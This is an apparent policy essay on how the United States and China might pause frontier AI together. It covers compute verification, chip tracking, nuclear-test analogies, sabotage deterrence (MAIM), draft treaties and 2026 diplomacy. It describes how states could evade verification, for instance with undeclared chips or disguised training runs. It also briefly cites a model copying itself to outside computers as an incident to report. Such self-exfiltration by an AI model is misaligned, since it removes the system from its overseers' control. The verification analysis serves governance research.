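Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a plan for a Chinese breakthrough but does not say what should be in it. Analysts would first have to determine whether the system was as capable as China claimed and whether China could control it. The players in RAND's exercise wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the first country with AGI would have a lasting advantage. If the advantage was temporary, the United States would have time to catch up without dropping its precautions. If the advantage was lasting, dropping them would add a second dangerous system with little chance of changing the result. The plan should therefore list the safeguards that the project will keep whatever China has built.

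## Slowing down together with a rival

A project that pauses alone risks letting its rival overtake it. To get the rival to slow down too, it would have to convince the rival that the danger is real, prove that its own work has stopped, find a way to check that the rival's work has also stopped, and decide in advance how to respond to cheating. Some of the tools for this would take years to develop, so a project that started developing them only after bad news would have very few of them.

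### Evidence a rival would believe

If American officials told Beijing that their own best model was dangerous, Chinese officials might suspect a trick, as they do in *AI 2027*. An experiment that Chinese scientists could repeat would be more convincing. Both countries train similar models in similar ways, so the project could describe the test that exposed the fault and let China run it on a Chinese model. This would show China how Americans test their models without revealing how they build them.

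A rival that was well behind might find no fault in its own weaker models, and would then want to examine the American one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using chips with a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. The rival's testers could then question the model without copying it, although existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Because it would be easy to train a model to misbehave for the test, the testers would also want proof that the project had not done so. A fault that appears in both countries' models is therefore much better evidence than any demonstration the project could give.

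### Why computing leaves no trace like enriched uranium

Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from forbidden work. The same chips do much the same arithmetic whether they are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. New numbers soon overwrite the old ones in memory, so an inspector who arrived a month late would see the same racks of chips as before. The finished model is a file that someone can copy and hide. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure how enriched uranium is. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power stations contains 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons material about 90 per cent. Dust on a wall can reveal enrichment that ended long ago.

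A pause is easiest to prove when the chips are off, because inspectors can count them and leave cameras behind. But a project would probably want to keep some chips running for safety research. It could keep a register of everything those chips did, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trusted. The aim is to show that any computing time missing from the register is too little for a forbidden training run.

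A site with 100,000 H100 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 70 million. If inspectors could account for all but 10 per cent of the site's chip-hours, a cheat could fit such a run into the remainder in about ten months. If they could account for all but 3 per cent, it would take 32 months. But if the cheat's algorithms became three times as efficient, the ten months would shrink to just over three.

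### Ways to check, and how soon they could be ready

Inspectors can use power readings to confirm that chips are off and to estimate a site's total activity. The readings are much less useful for determining what running chips are doing, since a state could disguise a training run as ordinary work. Limiting the connections between chips may work better. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a small group of chips can answer users' questions by itself. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

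Chips could also help to prove their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the reply must have come from within 150 kilometres of the server. However, anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from somewhere else.

Other controls would stop a chip from doing forbidden work. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless a regulator renews its licence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that such controls are possible but may take several years to develop and deploy. Another design, FlexHEG, puts a tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip to monitor its activity and block any work the agreement forbids. Its proposers think convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, and Scher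 and Thiergart expect one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes the field as "unevenly mature in practice".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines the methods in six layers, each of which could in principle detect cheating by itself. One layer uses features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. If each layer had an even chance of catching a cheat and the layers were independent, all six together would catch 98 per cent of cheats, and the three human layers alone would catch 88 per cent. In practice they would not be independent, because a government that keeps a secret programme small and its staff loyal weakens all the human layers at once. The human layers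 need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical ones until researchers have made substantial progress.

| Method | How soon it could be ready | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | At once, if the country lets them in | Keep chips that it never declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | With little preparation | Use a few loyal staff |
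| Satellites and electricity records | Now, for large sites | Spread the chips over small sites |
| Limits on connections between chips | After minor changes to existing equipment | Find training methods that need less communication |
| Rerunning declared work | After years of research, and once both sides trust the same computers | Design code and data to fool the check |
| Processors added beside existing chips | In about two years, for one design | Tamper with the device |
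| Controls built into new chips | In several years, plus the time to replace old chips | Extract the secret key |

A project that wanted a joint pause in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on people to verify it. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. But inspectors who can confirm that a site is idle will also learn where it is and how strong its defences are, which would help anyone planning to attack it.

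Hastings-Woodhouse would give the technical work to a separate project at a national laboratory such as Sandia, with Nvidia under contract. This project would not need the secrecy of the main one, so foreign scientists could help.

### The chips nobody has declared

Inspectors can only check chips they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that an agreement would fail first because of chips inspectors don't know about. They think inspectors could control known data centres, if necessary by cutting the power, and could track new chips from the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies supply their fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the chips.

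Chips already sold are much harder to trace. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners but identified the sites of only 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. But even if they found 99 per cent of the chips, about 200,000 would be missing. If those were as fast as H100s, a cheat would need only a seventh of them to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

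Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that limit could complete the same run in under ten months, and the algorithmic progress that Kaplan describes makes such a site more dangerous every year. A government that might one day want an agreement should start recording where chips go now, because the chips it loses track of before then will be the hardest to find later.

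### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. American analysts had accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Some of the disagreement arose because seismic waves lost less energy in the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than American ones of equal size.

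In 1988 the two countries tested their methods together. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada that August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They compared seismic readings with readings from a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it did so showed the size of the explosion. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect in December.

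For AI, each country could set up a small data centre, run a mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs, and let the other's inspectors try to tell them apart. Neither would have to reveal a frontier model. The inspectors' task would be harder than in 1988, because a computing job is easier to disguise than an explosion, which always shakes the ground. The 1988 experiment shows that rivals can work on verification while they are still competing, though it took place while relations were improving and helped to enforce a limit on the size of tests rather than a ban.

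### When the rival cheats

An unverified pause in nuclear testing ended badly in 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and within two months had exploded dozens of bombs, including the largest in history. It had evidently prepared while talks continued. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union, but did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

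A paused AI project would similarly need time to respond, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much it would have. In the paper's example, the rival is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less left to learn as the gap closes. But both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret advance would be faster the later it began. After a two-year pause, the rival could catch up in 5.7 months.

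Gan finds that deterring the rival becomes too expensive once the rival could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both sides also do matched safety research that each can check, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which would need far more favourable conditions. Limiting the production of new chips would help, because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

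These figures depend on assumed national payoffs and a made-up scenario, and Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets lost through it. The useful result is that a pause can become less stable even if everybody complies. Inspectors would have to improve their methods during the pause just to stay as effective as they were at the start.

Restarting in response to cheating would mean resuming work that both sides had considered too dangerous. An agreement should therefore provide for milder steps first, such as an inspection at a few days' notice, then a ban on chip sales. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear agreements can. The project would then not have to prove what was happening in a building it could not enter.

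### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries can restrain one another without an agreement. Rivals will sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and countries that expect this have less reason to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack power stations or data centres with computer viruses and, as a last resort, bomb them. To make accidental war less likely, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that countries agree on how such a conflict would escalate and build data centres away from cities.

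The threat works only if a country can detect a dangerous project and disrupt it in time. Barnett and Scher note that this requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for other countries to see in and interfere. Automated research would also leave less time to respond. If a project made a year's worth of ordinary progress every month, a rival that took two months to notice and another to prepare an attack would strike only after the project had made three years' worth of progress.

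Critics point out that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an obvious attack. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first on the basis of an intelligence estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as the "missile gap" was. Countries have not agreed how much progress would justify an attack. Bombing a data centre would also leave copies of the weights and the researchers' knowledge intact, and the country attacked might have nuclear weapons.

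Supporters reply that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter. A government may hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that a rival has a fair chance of disabling. Large projects are hard to hide because they need many chips and employees. Countries could also agree to treat fully automated AI research as a red line. Supporters also argue that the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone plans for it.

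These replies are fairly convincing while frontier AI depends on a few enormous sites and progress takes months, but much weaker if better algorithms allow smaller sites or automated research speeds up. For a project that wants to slow down, MAIM is mainly a reason to offer inspections early, before a nervous rival decides that only an attack can guarantee the slowdown.

### Treaties to halt and plans to share

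MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors keep checking them.

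The low limit leaves a large safety margin in case algorithms improve. But 16 chips fit into two servers, which satellites could not find, so the coalition would depend on tracing chips from the factory and on people willing to report violations. The treaty would also ban some research, which is harder to monitor than chips because a few people can do it on ordinary computers.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that countries build AGI jointly, following the model of Intelsat, the organisation they set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The only founders would be the United States and eight allies that share intelligence with it or supply its chip industry. Members would ban outside training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. Half the computing power would be in the United States, and every founder would hold a switch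 that could shut down the data centres.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds. The other founders would together hold 15 per cent, just enough to reach 67 per cent if they all voted with the United States. This would give allies a real check on an American president, which a national project would lack.

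It would do less to reassure China. China could join later and buy some of the remaining shares. If it stayed outside and behaved well, it could receive part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, but a government that feared American dominance might not trust that promise. The limit on outside training also looks too high, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of the computing power the limit allows. The draft's author has become more hesitant about the proposal, partly because companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

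### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Governments have agreed on far less than any of these proposals. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their officials held talks on AI around the time of the September summit, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, although Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

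The summit produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A project that had lost control of a model would need such a channel, so the two governments should settle both questions before anyone has to use it. They could start with a short list of incidents, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and rehearse reporting them.

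In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

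Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This goes further than the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips the same week. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

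On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of criminals. The compact would not limit how capable AI may become, and Trump's opposition to global rules is an obstacle. Still, independent checks and prompt incident reports would give a rival better reason to believe a warning.

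### Would a warning make the rival stop or hurry?

Evidence that a system is dangerous may also show that it is powerful. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, who already knew about the bomb from his spies, reportedly told his scientists to work faster, and he made the Soviet bomb a top priority after Hiroshima. Similarly, Baker and colleagues found that legislators in both the United States and China seemed to be backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

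The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 produced the opposite reaction. It frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The fright made them more careful, but they kept building weapons and testing them underground. The crisis had shown each side that it was in danger itself, whereas Stalin had learned from Truman's message only that his rival was ahead.

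The same warning can lower a rival's confidence of success and raise the value it places on winning. Suppose the rival's leaders, like the president in the earlier example, value winning alone at 15 and mutual restraint at 10. If a warning cut their chance of success to 60 per cent, racing would be worth 9, and they would prefer restraint as long as they trusted the other side. But if they also concluded from the warning that AI was more powerful than they had thought, and so valued winning alone at 20, racing would still be worth 12. Their confidence would have to fall below 50 per cent before they preferred restraint.

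The project should show the rival how control failed while revealing as little as possible about what the system can do. It should also let inspectors see that it has stopped, because a warning from a project that is still racing looks like an attempt to gain time. Even then, a rival that thinks it is about to win may carry on.

The incidents of summer 2026 are the closest thing to a real test of whether rivals would slow down together. Afterwards, Washington and Beijing agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Because the incidents did limited harm, they provide little evidence of how either government would react to proof that it could lose control of its own systems. The two countries could make a joint slowdown more likely by exchanging reports of ordinary safety failures now. Their scientists would then have practice in judging such reports,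 and some record of whether the other side's were honest, before they received one serious enough to justify a halt.
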